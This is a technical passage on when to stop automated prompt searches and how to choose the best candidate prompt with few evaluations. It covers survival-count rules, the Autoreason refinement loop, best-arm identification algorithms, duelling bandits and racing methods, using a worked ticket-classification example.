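A streak of ten failures has a probability of 33% after 5 versions, 50% after 10 and 91% after 100, so it is mildly surprising early in a search but expected later. For a streak to remain equally surprising, its length k must grow in proportion to t, the number of versions tested before it began.

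Krug's *Records in a changing world* reviews the theory behind this calculation. In this model, the probability that the nth draw is a new best is 1/n, regardless of when the earlier ones appeared. After 100 versions, the next one is a new best with probability 1/101, whether the last improvement came five tries ago or ninety. This is a problem for survival rules, because once the total number of versions tried is known, the length of the streak gives no further information about whether the next version will be a new best.

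New bests also become rare quickly. About 7 or 8 should appear in the first 1,000 versions. The search must double the number of versions it has tried to have an even chance of finding another. The average wait for the next one is infinite because the probability that the best of $t$ versions survives $k$ more, $t/(t+k)$, falls so slowly as $k$ grows.

*Approximately Optimal Spatial Design* (Wang, Le and Zidek, 2020) applies this theory to a random search for the best 10 of 30 possible sites for temperature monitors. The search reached the known optimum after about 80,000 draws. The theory predicts only about 12 new bests in that many draws, so a rule that stopped after a few hundred draws without improvement would almost certainly have missed the optimum. It is less clear that this would have mattered, because a simple greedy algorithm came within 0.02 of the optimal value of 80.09 in under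 a second.

*Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) describes a patience rule that, whenever a new best appears at step t, extends the search to at least a constant times t. With a constant of 2, the search stops once it has gone as many steps without a new best as it took to reach the last one. If the versions are exchangeable, the chance of a streak long enough to stop the search is 50%, and lowering it to 5% would take a constant of 20. A footnote adds that one should ideally accept a new best only if the improvement is statistically significant.

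A language model that reads the incumbent's failures lies somewhere between the two cases. Krug also covers sequences in which candidates get steadily better, and there the probability of a new best levels off instead of shrinking towards zero. If scores follow a Gumbel distribution (a common model for maxima) with scale b, and their average rises by c per draw, the probability settles at $1 - e^{-c/b}$. If the average rises by a tenth of b per draw, the probability settles at 9.5%, and a fixed k would be adequate.

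The spacing of acceptances in the log can help identify which case applies. Acceptances at rounds 1, 2, 5, 12 and 30 look like draws from a pool, while evenly spaced ones suggest a constant p. When in doubt, patience should grow with t, provided that the acceptance rule improves accuracy on average. If it doesn't, as with greedy acceptance on 100 tickets, a longer search lowers accuracy further.

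### Autoreason

*Autoreason* (SHL0MS, 2026) compares several values of k in a loop where language models refine documents such as a go-to-market strategy or a remote-work policy. The loop doesn't optimize prompts, so the results apply to prompt search only by analogy.

On each pass, a critic lists problems with the incumbent text, an author revises it in response, and a third agent combines the incumbent and the revision into a synthesis. Three judges then rank the three texts without knowing which is which. First place earns 3 points, second 2 and third 1, and the incumbent wins ties. Every agent has no memory of earlier passes. The loop stops when the incumbent has won two passes in a row.

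With Claude Sonnet 4, the loop stopped on all five writing tasks after 10 to 28 passes. Seven language-model judges then compared the results with those of four simpler strategies, such as repeatedly asking the model to improve the document. Autoreason came first on three tasks. The judges in the loop were also language models, all copies of one model, so their errors are likely to coincide. SHL0MS has published blinded materials for human raters, but the paper contains no human ratings.

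The choice of k = 2 is based on 17 trajectories, which SHL0MS examined under four thresholds. The last column below, which isn't from the paper, applies the waiting-time formula to an incumbent that survives two passes in three throughout the run.

| k | Trajectories that stopped | Average pass at the stop | Formula with s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 of 17 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 17 of 17 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
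| 3 | 13 of 17 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 9 of 17 | 9.1 | 12.2 |

SHL0MS calls k = 1 premature because a later pass displaced the incumbent in 94% of the runs. But incumbents were also displaced in runs that continued past k = 2, and the paper gives no percentage for those. The main evidence that k = 2 was late enough is a single comparison on one task, in which six of seven judges preferred the text from pass 15 to the text from pass 25. The averages also match the formula closely up to k = 3, so they would look much the same if survival had nothing to do with improving quality. For k = 4, the paper's average is probably too low because it leaves out the eight trajectories that never stopped.

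The table also conflicts with the rest of the paper. The stopping passes reported elsewhere for nine of the 17 trajectories add up to 125, so the average for k = 2 must be above 7, but the table gives 3.9. The table also shows every trajectory stopping at k = 2, although one of the five repeated runs of the strategy task hit its cap of 30 passes. The table surely ranks the thresholds correctly by number of passes, but its exact figures aren't reliable.

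The repeated runs are more informative. The other four runs of the strategy task stopped after 6, 8, 14 and 17 passes and produced final texts of similar length. In a separate test with three runs of each of the five tasks, all 15 runs stopped, after between 2 and 15 passes (7.3 on average).

If the three judges ranked the texts at random, the incumbent would win about 40% of passes, including ties, which go to the incumbent, and it would take about 9 passes on average to win two in a row. The judges were clearly not choosing at random, since separate panels often preferred the final texts to those of other methods. Still, stopping at around pass 7 is no evidence that a run's text had reached a ceiling.

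The rule failed to stop the search with a stronger model. On the notification-system task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran for 50 passes without stopping, and the incumbent won only 6. At that survival rate, two wins in a row take about 78 passes on average, so it is unsurprising that the run didn't stop within 50. The resulting text came last among the five methods. The synthesis won at least 30 of the 50 passes, and the document kept drifting without getting better. Limiting the scope sometimes helped. On a 500-word startup pitch with fixed facts, the same model stopped at pass 10 and came first, but on a constrained policy task, none of five runs stopped within 25 passes.

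SHL0MS then required a challenger to win by at least 2 points. With this margin the search stopped again, at pass 15, or at pass 17 in combination with other changes, but the quality of the text didn't recover. A seven-judge panel gave the two resulting texts 23 and 26 points out of 49, better than the 11 for the version that never stopped but far below the 43 for plain critique and revision. The incumbent had won only 3 of the 15 passes under the margin rule, so the text had already been replaced 12 times when the counter reached 2.

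Removing parts of the loop produced the opposite problem. The full version took 24 passes on the strategy task. Without the synthesis, the incumbent won the first two passes and the loop stopped, with a text of 907 words instead of 1,432. Without the separate revision, it stopped after 3 passes. SHL0MS concludes that both challengers are needed for real competition. These are single runs of a process whose length varies widely, and an incumbent that faces one challenger instead of two will survive more often by chance alone. But the direction makes sense, because an incumbent reaches k consecutive wins sooner against weak challengers. A streak can therefore come from a strong incumbent or a weak proposer, and the streak alone isn't enough to tell which.

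The judges also affect when the search stops. Asking them to reason step by step before ranking reduced the number of passes on the strategy task from 14 or 15 to 5, with the same authors and k.

### When counting is good enough

A survival rule needs no calls beyond those the loop already makes. It also needs no score scale, only a verdict on which version won. This suits tasks such as writing replies to customers, where a judge can often compare two texts more easily than it can grade one.

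Under a survival rule, "no change" is also a normal result. Many refinement loops instead replace the text on every pass. In the Autoreason experiments, repeatedly asking Claude Haiku 3.5 for minimal improvements shrank a strategy document from 205 to 78 words over 15 passes. With Sonnet 4, critique and revision scored 16 of 21 points after 15 passes but only 11 after 90. The survival counter only determines when the loop ends; protection against this decline comes from keeping the incumbent by default, which a search with a fixed budget can also do.

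Counting survived challenges works best when the evaluator is nearly noise-free, such as a deterministic program, and each round takes little enough time and compute to allow a long streak. When scores are noisy, the count is better used as a backup to a budget, with an acceptance rule that rarely admits bad challengers. The count should restart whenever the user changes the proposer, because surviving the old proposer's challengers is weak evidence that the incumbent will survive the new one's.

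A user who wants the upper bound on p to hold can collect the streak separately, after the search. The user freezes the winner, fixes the number of challengers in advance and runs all of them against the winner on fresh items. If there are 29 challengers and all of them fail, the user can conclude with 95% confidence that this proposer would displace the winner less than 10% of the time under the same test. The ticket company would need 2,900 fresh tickets for this check, at 100 per comparison.

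## Choosing from a fixed set of candidates with best-arm identification

A survival rule compares challengers with the incumbent one at a time and records only the verdicts. If the proposer has already written all its candidates, the user can instead look for the best one with as few evaluations as possible. Statisticians call this problem *best-arm identification*, after the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each candidate prompt is an *arm*, and running it on one random test item is a *pull*, which gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The goal in the ordinary bandit problem is to collect as much total reward as possible, but in best-arm identification only the quality of the final choice matters.

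The problem has two forms. In the *fixed-confidence* form, the user sets an acceptable error probability δ, and the algorithm keeps pulling until it can identify the best arm with probability at least 1 − δ. In the *fixed-budget* form, the user sets the number of pulls, and the algorithm allocates them to identify the best arm as reliably as possible. Only fixed-confidence algorithms provide a stopping rule, but most optimizers run on a budget, and fixed-budget algorithms have had more influence on prompt selection.

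### How hard a pool is

Suppose the ticket company has eight prompts. One has a true accuracy of 74%, three have 70% and four have 66%. The company doesn't know which is which.

As in a single comparison, the number of pulls needed to tell two prompts apart grows as $1/\Delta^2$, where Δ is the gap between their accuracies. Adding this up over all the prompts except the best gives the usual measure of difficulty:

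$$H = \sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \frac{1}{\Delta_i^2} = \frac{3}{0.04^2} + \frac{4}{0.08^2} = 1{,}875 + 625 = 2{,}500.$$

The number of evaluations needed is H multiplied by a factor that depends on the algorithm, the noise and the desired confidence. H also shows how those evaluations are divided among the prompts, with three quarters here going to the three prompts at 70%.

Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, calculated H for six real selection problems. For 154 language models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, H was 966 with one clear winner included and 4,462 without it. For 205 prompts tried with a single model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, H was 107,445. Selecting prompts was harder than selecting models on the two benchmarks where they tried both, possibly because prompts for the same model tend to perform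 alike.

### Stopping at a chosen confidence

Successive elimination is the simplest fixed-confidence algorithm. In the version by Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, every remaining arm gets one pull per round. With n arms at the start, the margin of error after t rounds is

$$\alpha_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(c\,n\,t^2/\delta)}{t}},$$

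where c is a constant slightly above 4. The algorithm drops every arm whose average is at least $2\alpha_t$ below the highest average, and it stops when one arm is left. The n in the formula allows for watching n arms at once, and the $t^2$ allows for checking after every round. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average stays within $\alpha_t$ of the truth in every round. The best arm then never falls far enough behind for the algorithm to drop it.

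In the ticket pool with δ = 5%, the 66% prompts would drop out after about 16,000 evaluations each and the 70% prompts after about 72,000, for a total of roughly 350,000. About half of that total arises because the paper's inequality is looser than necessary, and newer confidence intervals are tighter still. Even with these improvements, the textbook version is impractical for choosing between eight prompts.

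In each round, LUCB (short for "lower and upper confidence bound") pulls only the current leader and the rival with the highest upper confidence bound, the arm most likely to overtake it. It stops when the leader's lower bound is above that rival's upper bound. LUCB stops pulling weak arms, but it can return to them if the leaders turn out worse than they looked.

Track-and-Stop, which Garivier and Kaufmann introduced in 2016, takes the current averages as the true accuracies after each pull and calculates which division of pulls would most quickly rule out every other arm as the best. It then pulls the arm that is furthest behind its share. The stopping rule compares how well the data fit the current averages with how well they fit the closest set of accuracies under which a different arm is best. The search stops when the logarithm of that likelihood ratio passes a threshold, commonly $\ln((1+\ln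 t)/\delta)$ after t pulls. As δ shrinks towards zero, the average number of pulls approaches the theoretical minimum.

For the ticket pool, the ideal division gives 32% of evaluations to the best prompt, 18% to each of the 70% prompts and 3% to each of the 66% prompts. An algorithm that is 95% reliable on every possible pool needs at least about 6,000 evaluations on average for this one, and Track-and-Stop with the common threshold would take around 12,000. These figures assume that each prompt runs on its own random tickets. Racing methods run all the prompts on the same tickets, which cancels part of the noise.

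### Near-ties

Suppose one of the 70% prompts has an accuracy of 73% instead. Its term in H rises from 625 to 10,000, and H rises from 2,500 to 11,875. The company would do almost five times as much work, most of it to avoid choosing a prompt that is one percentage point worse. If two prompts tie for best at exactly 74%, successive elimination will most likely never stop, because there is no difference in accuracy for it to detect. Ties are a realistic problem for prompts, since a proposer often writes paraphrases that perform the same.

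The remedy is to accept any arm within a tolerance ε of the best. Even-Dar and colleagues show that successive elimination can do this if it also stops once every surviving arm has had a number of pulls proportional to $\ln(k/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, where k is the number of survivors, and returns the arm with the highest average. Each rival's term in the total number of pulls is then at most about $1/\varepsilon^2$. With a tolerance of 2 points, the 73% prompt's term is capped at 2,500 instead of 10,000. The algorithm might return that prompt instead of the 74% one, but the company accepted that outcome when it set the tolerance. A sensible ε is the smallest gain worth finding, which is also used in sample-size calculations.

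The tolerance also makes possible Even-Dar and colleagues' *median elimination*, which drops the worse half of the arms in each round and only needs some almost-best arm to finish in the upper half. For large pools, this removes a factor of ln n from the number of evaluations needed. For small pools, the method's large constants outweigh that gain. With ε = 2 points and δ = 5%, the first round on the ticket pool would take about six million evaluations, whereas giving all eight prompts the same number of pulls would take about 460,000 in total by the paper's formula. Halving the pool has nevertheless been very successful in the fixed-budget form.

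### Sequential halving

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) presents one algorithm for each form of the problem, and both come close to the theoretical limits. The fixed-budget algorithm, *sequential halving*, needs no confidence intervals. It splits the budget equally over $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds. In each round it divides the pulls evenly among the remaining arms, then drops the half with the lower averages. The number of pulls per arm therefore roughly doubles each round, so the final comparisons, which tend to be the closest, get the most data.

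With eight prompts there are three rounds. A budget of 2,400 evaluations allows 800 in each:

| Round | Prompts | Tickets per prompt | Chance that the 74% prompt stays in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 100 | 90% |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 91% |
| 3 | 2 | 400 | 91% |

Overall, the company ends up with the best prompt about 75% of the time. This calculation uses only the current round's scores, and including earlier scores would improve the odds somewhat. When the company ends up with a different prompt, it is almost always one of the 70% prompts, so the average accuracy of the chosen prompt is about 73%.

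Giving every prompt 300 tickets would find the best one about 70% of the time, with an average accuracy only 0.2 points lower, so sequential halving has a modest advantage in a small pool like this. The size of the budget matters more. With 4,800 evaluations, sequential halving would find the best prompt nearly 90% of the time. It saves more evaluations when a pool contains many obviously bad candidates, because an equal split keeps testing them until the end.

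Sequential halving always returns a winner, but it doesn't estimate how likely that winner is to be the best. Calculating the 75% figure requires knowing the true accuracies. If all eight prompts were equally good, the procedure would still return a winner, with no indication that they were tied. A user who needs a confidence statement has to test the winner separately.

### TRIPLE

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) appear to have been the first to treat prompt selection systematically as a fixed-budget problem, in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*. Earlier optimizers mostly scored every candidate on all the development data. Some used UCB, which always pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. Shi and colleagues argue that UCB is inefficient for finding the best arm because it was designed to collect reward.

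Their framework, TRIPLE, can use any fixed-budget algorithm. They tested sequential halving and a variant called continuous rejection, which can drop a prompt after any pull instead of waiting for the end of a round. For each task, a language model wrote 30 candidate prompts, and the selection method had 150 evaluations to choose among them. With GPT-3.5, sequential halving chose prompts with an average relative improvement in test accuracy of 15% over even division and 5% over UCB across 12 tasks. With Llama 2, the improvements were 15% and 6%. The 12 tasks come from a set of 47 and exclude those on which all the prompts did very well or very badly, where selection could make little difference.

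The budget is small. Thirty prompts need five rounds of 30 evaluations, so each prompt gets only one test item in the first round, and a single right or wrong answer helps to decide which half to keep. The method still beats even division, which suggests that the prompts differed greatly. On one task, which required words starting with a given letter, a prompt chosen by even division reached 41% accuracy and one chosen by continuous rejection reached 65%.

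The advantage disappears with larger budgets. At 10 evaluations per prompt, continuous rejection was still 9.7% better than even division, but at 30 per prompt all the methods performed about the same. Shi and colleagues explain that every method could identify the optimal prompts by then. In the ticket pool, however, 30 tickets per prompt would find the best one less than a third of the time. TRIPLE's results are good evidence for early rounds of a search, when some candidates are far better than others, but weaker evidence for late rounds, when the remaining differences are a few points.

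Two further variants share information between prompts by using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each prompt's meaning. One groups similar prompts, finds the best group and then searches within it. The other trains a model to predict a prompt's score from its embedding and eliminates prompts with low predicted scores. Both work even when there are more prompts than evaluations. With 150 prompts and a budget of 100 evaluations, they outperformed two earlier embedding-based methods by 16% to 45% on average.

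Shi and colleagues also tested TRIPLE inside two complete optimizers, APE and APO. APE generates a single pool of 30 prompts and originally divided evaluations evenly among them. On all 12 tasks, this even division ranked last of the four selection methods tested. APO generates ten prompts in each of three iterations, using criticism of the earlier prompts. TRIPLE's prediction-based variant had the best average rank in APO, ahead of APO's own UCB selection.

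### Later work on adaptive evaluation

Zhou and colleagues use a fixed-budget method called UCB-E. It pulls the arm with the largest value of

$$\text{average score} + \sqrt{a/\text{number of pulls}},$$

where a larger a makes the method explore more. Despite the similar name, it suits best-arm identification better than UCB does, because its exploration term is large enough to keep testing the close rivals. On AlpacaEval without the clear winner, it always found the best model after 8% of all possible evaluations, while simpler baselines needed 80% to 90%. Across the six problems, the savings were 85% to 95%.

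UCB-E performs far better in practice than its theory guarantees. For the ticket pool, the bound requires about 875,000 evaluations for 95% confidence. The bound also assumes that the user sets a using H, which depends on the unknown accuracies. Zhou and colleagues instead set a = 1 because this worked best. The theory is therefore useful for deciding which arm to pull next, but not for choosing a budget.

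Their second method uses similarities among many of the test items. If a prompt fails on one billing ticket, it will probably fail on similar ones. The method fills in missing scores by *low-rank factorization*, which describes every prompt and every item by a few hidden numbers and uses them to predict the prompt's score on the item. It also picks the items whose predicted scores are most uncertain. This saved about another 10% of all possible evaluations on the hard prompt-selection problems, but plain UCB-E was slightly better on easy ones.

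Predicted scores can be wrong in a way that favors one candidate. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) introduces PULSE, a method that corrects the predictions with real results. Each time PULSE scores a new item, it uses the difference between the real and predicted scores to remove the bias from the estimate. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. If the real and predicted scores have a correlation of ρ, the correction can multiply the variance by as little as $1-\rho^2$, so a correlation of 0.7 would about halve it. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. However, it relies on an existing table of scores from other models, and an optimizer may have no comparable data at the start of a run.

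Both papers define "best" as best on a fixed benchmark, so no uncertainty remains once a method has scored every item. The ticket company cares about future tickets, and a one-item lead on 784 items is almost no evidence of a lead on those. Zhou and colleagues partly allow for this by also counting a choice as correct if it is within a small tolerance of the best, or if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two.

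Other work uses selection methods inside larger systems or reduces the number of labels instead of calls. *GAAPO* (2025) uses successive halving to choose among 50 candidate prompts in each generation of a genetic algorithm, and reports that this takes about 1,200 calls instead of 2,500. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) also uses successive halving, to choose among small add-on modules for a language model, but gives each candidate a fixed number of evaluations in the first few rounds so that one unlucky answer doesn't eliminate a good candidate. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) chooses which items to label, and needed 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative on 23 datasets.

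These savings depend on how much the candidates differ in performance. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that distinguishing models with similar performance may require almost the full benchmark, and that fixed-budget methods redistribute the budget without reducing it.

Many products also have requirements that the best prompt must satisfy. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends round-by-round elimination to this case. After each round, its algorithm ranks all the prompts that appear to meet the requirement above all those that don't, and keeps the top of the list. On two summarization benchmarks, it recovered over 80% and over 90% of the best allowed prompt's performance, compared with 20% to 50% for the baselines. However, if the best prompt only just meets the requirement,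 the search becomes harder, as it does with a near-tie. Suppose the ticket prompt must catch 95% of security reports and the best prompt catches 95.5%. Under the paper's definition, no gap can then exceed 0.5 points, because the algorithm has to establish that the winner meets the requirement. Every rival therefore adds at least 40,000 to H, even one with far lower accuracy.

### Pairwise judges and duelling bandits

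A judge that compares two replies to a customer doesn't produce a score for each prompt, but its comparisons may be more informative than scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a language model choose the better of two responses to the same question. Its choices captured 21% of the possible improvement over random choice when it scored the responses separately, and 61% when it compared them directly. One reason is that the separate scores were often too coarse to distinguish the responses, and tied in 67% of pairs. These results concern single responses, whereas a prompt's quality is an average over many responses.

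In *duelling bandits*, each pull compares two arms and reveals only the winner. The best arm can be defined as the *Condorcet winner*, which beats every other arm more than half the time. There may not be one, because a judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The usual fallback is the *Copeland winner*, which beats the largest number of opponents. Copeland scores ignore margins, so winning 51% of duels against an opponent counts as much as winning 90%. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 28 for eight prompts to 435 for thirty.

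Wu and colleagues' Prompt Duel Optimizer uses the double Thompson sampling algorithm to avoid testing every pair of prompts equally. It first narrows the candidates to those that might still beat the most opponents. For each pair, it then randomly draws a win rate that is plausible given the results so far, and picks the candidate that wins the most pairings under these rates. To choose an opponent, it excludes prompts that this candidate has clearly beaten, draws new win rates and picks the prompt that does best against it. It then compares the two prompts and adds the result to that pair's record.

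The method has a proven bound on *regret*, the total shortfall from duelling with prompts that aren't the best. The objection to UCB applies here too, since low regret during testing isn't the company's goal. The optimizer also has no stopping condition, so it runs a preset number of rounds and returns the current Copeland winner. A fixed-confidence version would need to stop when the confidence intervals for the winner's pairings were narrow enough to settle its rank.

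The judge's instructions also matter. On multiple-choice questions, Wu and colleagues tell the judge to pick the correct answer if the two answers differ, and to compare the quality of the reasoning if they are the same. Two prompts for the ticket classifier would usually give the same answer, so the judge would decide most duels on reasoning rather than accuracy.

A simpler approach is to turn the comparisons back into scores. An earlier version of *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) counts a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and gives each arm its average result against sampled opponents. All the ordinary algorithms and their stopping conditions then apply. The average depends on the mix of opponents, so ten near-copies of one weak prompt would inflate the score of any prompt that beats it. For an optimizer, the incumbent is the natural common opponent.

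None of this corrects a judge that systematically prefers the wrong prompt. In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that when a judge's bias can differ between candidates, no number of judge scores can guarantee finding the best one. Their method has the judge score every output, at perhaps $0.01 a call, and asks people to check some of them, at perhaps $0.20 each. It can send doubtful cases to people more often, as long as every case has some chance of being checked. It then weights each checked case by the inverse of that chance, because a plain average would overrepresent the doubtful cases. An LUCB-style rule stops the process when the corrected intervals separate the leader from the rest.

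Ao and colleagues also point out that one human label can be used to evaluate several candidates. Once a person has recorded a ticket's correct category, all eight prompts can be scored against it. Sequential halving with 2,400 evaluations would then need only 700 labelled tickets.

### Asking whether anything beats the incumbent

Often the user only needs to know whether any challenger is good enough to replace the incumbent, not which arm is best. If no challenger is good enough, the search may be over. In this problem, called *1-identification*, the algorithm is given a known threshold and must return one arm whose mean reaches it, or "none" if there isn't one, and be correct with probability at least 1 − δ. *Near Optimal Non-asymptotic Sample Complexity of 1-Identification* (Li and Cheung, 2025) gives the example of a firm that has run one advertising campaign for years and wants to know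 whether any new campaign is more effective.

The two possible answers have very different costs. To answer yes, the algorithm needs convincing evidence about just one good arm. To answer "none", it has to rule out every arm. For small δ, the leading terms are

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta_{\text{best}}^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta} \quad\text{for yes,}\qquad \sum_{i}\frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta_i^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta} \quad\text{for "none",}$$

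where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one pull and the gaps are now distances from the threshold.

Suppose the company's incumbent is known to have an accuracy of 70% and a replacement must reach 72%. With the eight-prompt pool, a variance of 0.21 and δ = 5%, confirming that a good enough prompt exists takes about 3,100 evaluations. Without the 74% prompt, confirming that none of the other seven is good enough takes about 10,800. In this example, justifying a decision to stop searching takes about three and a half times as many evaluations as justifying a replacement, and the number grows with each additional challenger.

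A basic algorithm for this problem pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. It answers "yes" when some arm's lower confidence bound rises above the threshold, and "none" when every arm's upper bound falls below it. Li and Cheung's algorithm alternates between two phases. It first searches for a promising arm using a loose error probability, then tests that arm with separate pulls using a strict error probability. If the arm fails the test, the search resumes. The algorithm answers "none" only after the error probability in the search phase has also become strict. Its expected number of pulls is close to the theoretical lower bound for both answers, apart from logarithmic factors.

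The threshold should include a minimum worthwhile gain, as it does in this example. If the company set it at exactly 70%, a paraphrase that performs the same as the incumbent would sit on the threshold, and the algorithm could keep testing the paraphrase forever if no better prompt existed.

The theory also assumes the threshold is known. The firm in Li and Cheung's example has years of data on its old campaign, but an optimizer's incumbent usually has only one noisy score, which selection tends to inflate. If the incumbent's recorded accuracy is 74% when its true accuracy is 70%, the threshold is 4 points too high, and the algorithm will wrongly return "none" when the best candidate falls between the two. Rescoring the incumbent on fresh items gives a fairer threshold. The user can also add the incumbent to the pool as another arm, though this makes the problem harder.

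### Pools that keep growing

An answer of "none" applies only to the challengers that already exist, not to the one the proposer would write next. This is the main mismatch between best-arm identification and automated search. The theory assumes a pool that is complete before testing starts, and fresh random items for every pull. Zhou and colleagues list the fixed-size table of candidates and items as a limitation of their methods. Wu and colleagues' regret bound applies to a fixed pool, but their optimizer regularly adds mutated versions of its best prompt.

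The optimizer in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* breaks both assumptions. It scores the first prompt on 16 random items to estimate the noise, then uses that estimate to set the size of a fixed slice of the data. All later candidates run on this same slice, and any that scores higher than the incumbent replaces it. The proposer also sees up to three items from the slice that the incumbent failed. New prompts are therefore written in response to the items used to score them, so their scores are no longer independent evidence of how they will do on other data. Reusing items this way saves evaluations, but the error probabilities in this section no longer hold.

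Some optimizers avoid the first problem by working in batches. When TRIPLE runs inside APO, each iteration's ten prompts form a complete pool. The algorithm's guarantee then applies only to the choice within each batch, so the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of batches.

A method can also finish searching before it chooses a winner. The method in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) spends 30% of the full-evaluation budget on the search for better agent software. It scores the first ten working candidates on all 300 items and later ones on only 60, which is enough to guide the proposer. After the search, the pool is complete, and successive halving picks the winner. The first cut leaves 30 candidates with scores on 30 items. The method then scores these on 60 items and keeps 15, scores those on 120 and keeps 8, and scores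 the last 8 on all 300. From the point where 30 remain, this takes up to 3,240 further evaluations, compared with 8,100 to score all 30 on every item. Best-arm identification fits this final step much better than it fits the search, although the winner's score still needs a check on items that the search never used.

*Infinitely-many-armed bandits* handle the growing pool by treating the proposer as a source from which the algorithm can always draw another arm. The distribution of arm quality is unknown. No algorithm can find the best of infinitely many arms, so *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2023) instead sets the goal of finding an arm that is within ε of the top fraction η of the source, with probability at least 1 − δ.

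For the ticket company, η is how rare a better prompt must be before it is no longer worth looking for. The company needs 29 draws to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one prompt from the top 10%, by the same calculation as for 29 straight survivals, and 59 draws for the top 5%. It must then identify a nearly best prompt among those drawn, which is an ordinary best-arm problem with a tolerance. Either step can fail, so the total error probability has to cover both.

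This gives the search a stopping point without a fixed list of candidates. The guarantee assumes that the source stays the same, which holds if the proposer writes every prompt from the task description alone. A proposer that edits the incumbent changes the source with each acceptance. After the company accepts the 74% prompt, the next challengers are edits of that prompt. The top 10% of the old source is then no longer the relevant comparison, and the company would have to start drawing again.

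## Racing candidates on shared test items

In a *race*, unlike in most best-arm algorithms, all the remaining prompts run on the same tickets, so every comparison is paired.

### How a race works

The user shuffles the selection set and cuts it into blocks of, say, 100 items. Every candidate runs on the first block. The user then calculates how far each candidate trails the leader and divides this gap by the standard error of the paired difference. Candidates whose ratio exceeds a chosen threshold drop out, and the survivors run on the next block. Each comparison uses all the items run so far. The race ends when one candidate remains, when the items or the budget run out, or when the differences between the survivors are too small to matter.

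Consider again the ticket company's eight prompts, one with an accuracy of 74%, three with 70% and four with 66%. Suppose that the best prompt and any rival disagree on 20% of tickets, and that the company drops a prompt once it trails by 2.7 standard errors. That threshold comes from dividing a two-sided error rate of 5% among the best prompt's seven rivals. The expected difference reaches it when

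$$\Delta = 2.7\sqrt{\frac{q-\Delta^2}{n}}, \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{2.7^2\,(q-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}.$$

This gives about 220 tickets for an 8-point gap and 900 for a 4-point gap.

| Prompts | Tickets each | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 66% | 220 | 880 |
| Three at 70% | 900 | 2,700 |
| One at 74% | 900 | 900 |
| Total | | 4,480 |

Running all eight prompts on 900 tickets would take 7,200 evaluations, so the race saves 38%. All of the saving comes from dropping the four weakest prompts early. If all seven rivals were 70% accurate, the race would save almost nothing. Testing the prompts on the same tickets halves the number of tickets needed in either case.

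These are typical figures, and any one race can take longer. In a single check at 900 tickets, a 70% prompt has only an even chance of trailing by at least 2.7 standard errors, and raising that chance to 90% takes about 1,960 tickets. The company can stop sooner, though, because the prompt with the highest score after 900 tickets is the best one about 99% of the time, even if the race hasn't eliminated the others. Capping the number of items is therefore more sensible than running the race until only one prompt is left.

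### From Hoeffding races to irace

Maron and Moore, in *Hoeffding Races* (1994), introduced racing as a way to choose between prediction models. Every model predicts the same randomly chosen data point, and the algorithm updates each model's average error. It also puts a margin around each average. With m models, N data points and a total error probability of δ, the margin after n points is

$$\varepsilon_n = B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2mN/\delta)}{2n}},$$

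where B is the range of possible errors on one point. A model drops out when even its lowest plausible error is above the highest plausible error of the best model. The factor mN divides δ among all the models and all the points, so the guarantee covers the entire race: with probability at least 1 − δ, the best model is never eliminated.

With δ = 5%, that protection would take roughly 98,000 evaluations in the ticket pool. The 66% prompts would drop out after about 4,900 tickets and the 70% prompts after about 19,600. The formula assumes the largest variance that pass-or-fail scores can have. It also gives each prompt its own margin, so it doesn't benefit from testing the prompts on the same tickets. Maron and Moore call the bound extremely pessimistic.

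Even so, racing saved a lot of work when some models were clearly better. On a robot-control problem with 95 models, the race made 15,637 predictions instead of 92,340 and left six models. On a pool-shot problem, 75 of 95 models survived and the race saved only 10% of the work. None of the six races that Maron and Moore report ended with a single winner, but the model with the lowest error on the full data was always among the survivors.

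F-Race, from 2002, replaced these margins with a Friedman test, which ranks the candidates from best to worst on each test item. The null hypothesis is that all candidates are equally good, which would make every ranking equally likely. If the test rejects it, F-Race compares the apparent best candidate with each of the others and drops those that are significantly worse, as *Tuning metaheuristics by sequential optimization of regression models* (2018) describes. Otherwise all candidates continue. Ranks are useful when items have very different scales, such as when some problems take a second to solve and others take an hour. They add nothing on pass-or-fail tickets, because they can only place passes above failures.

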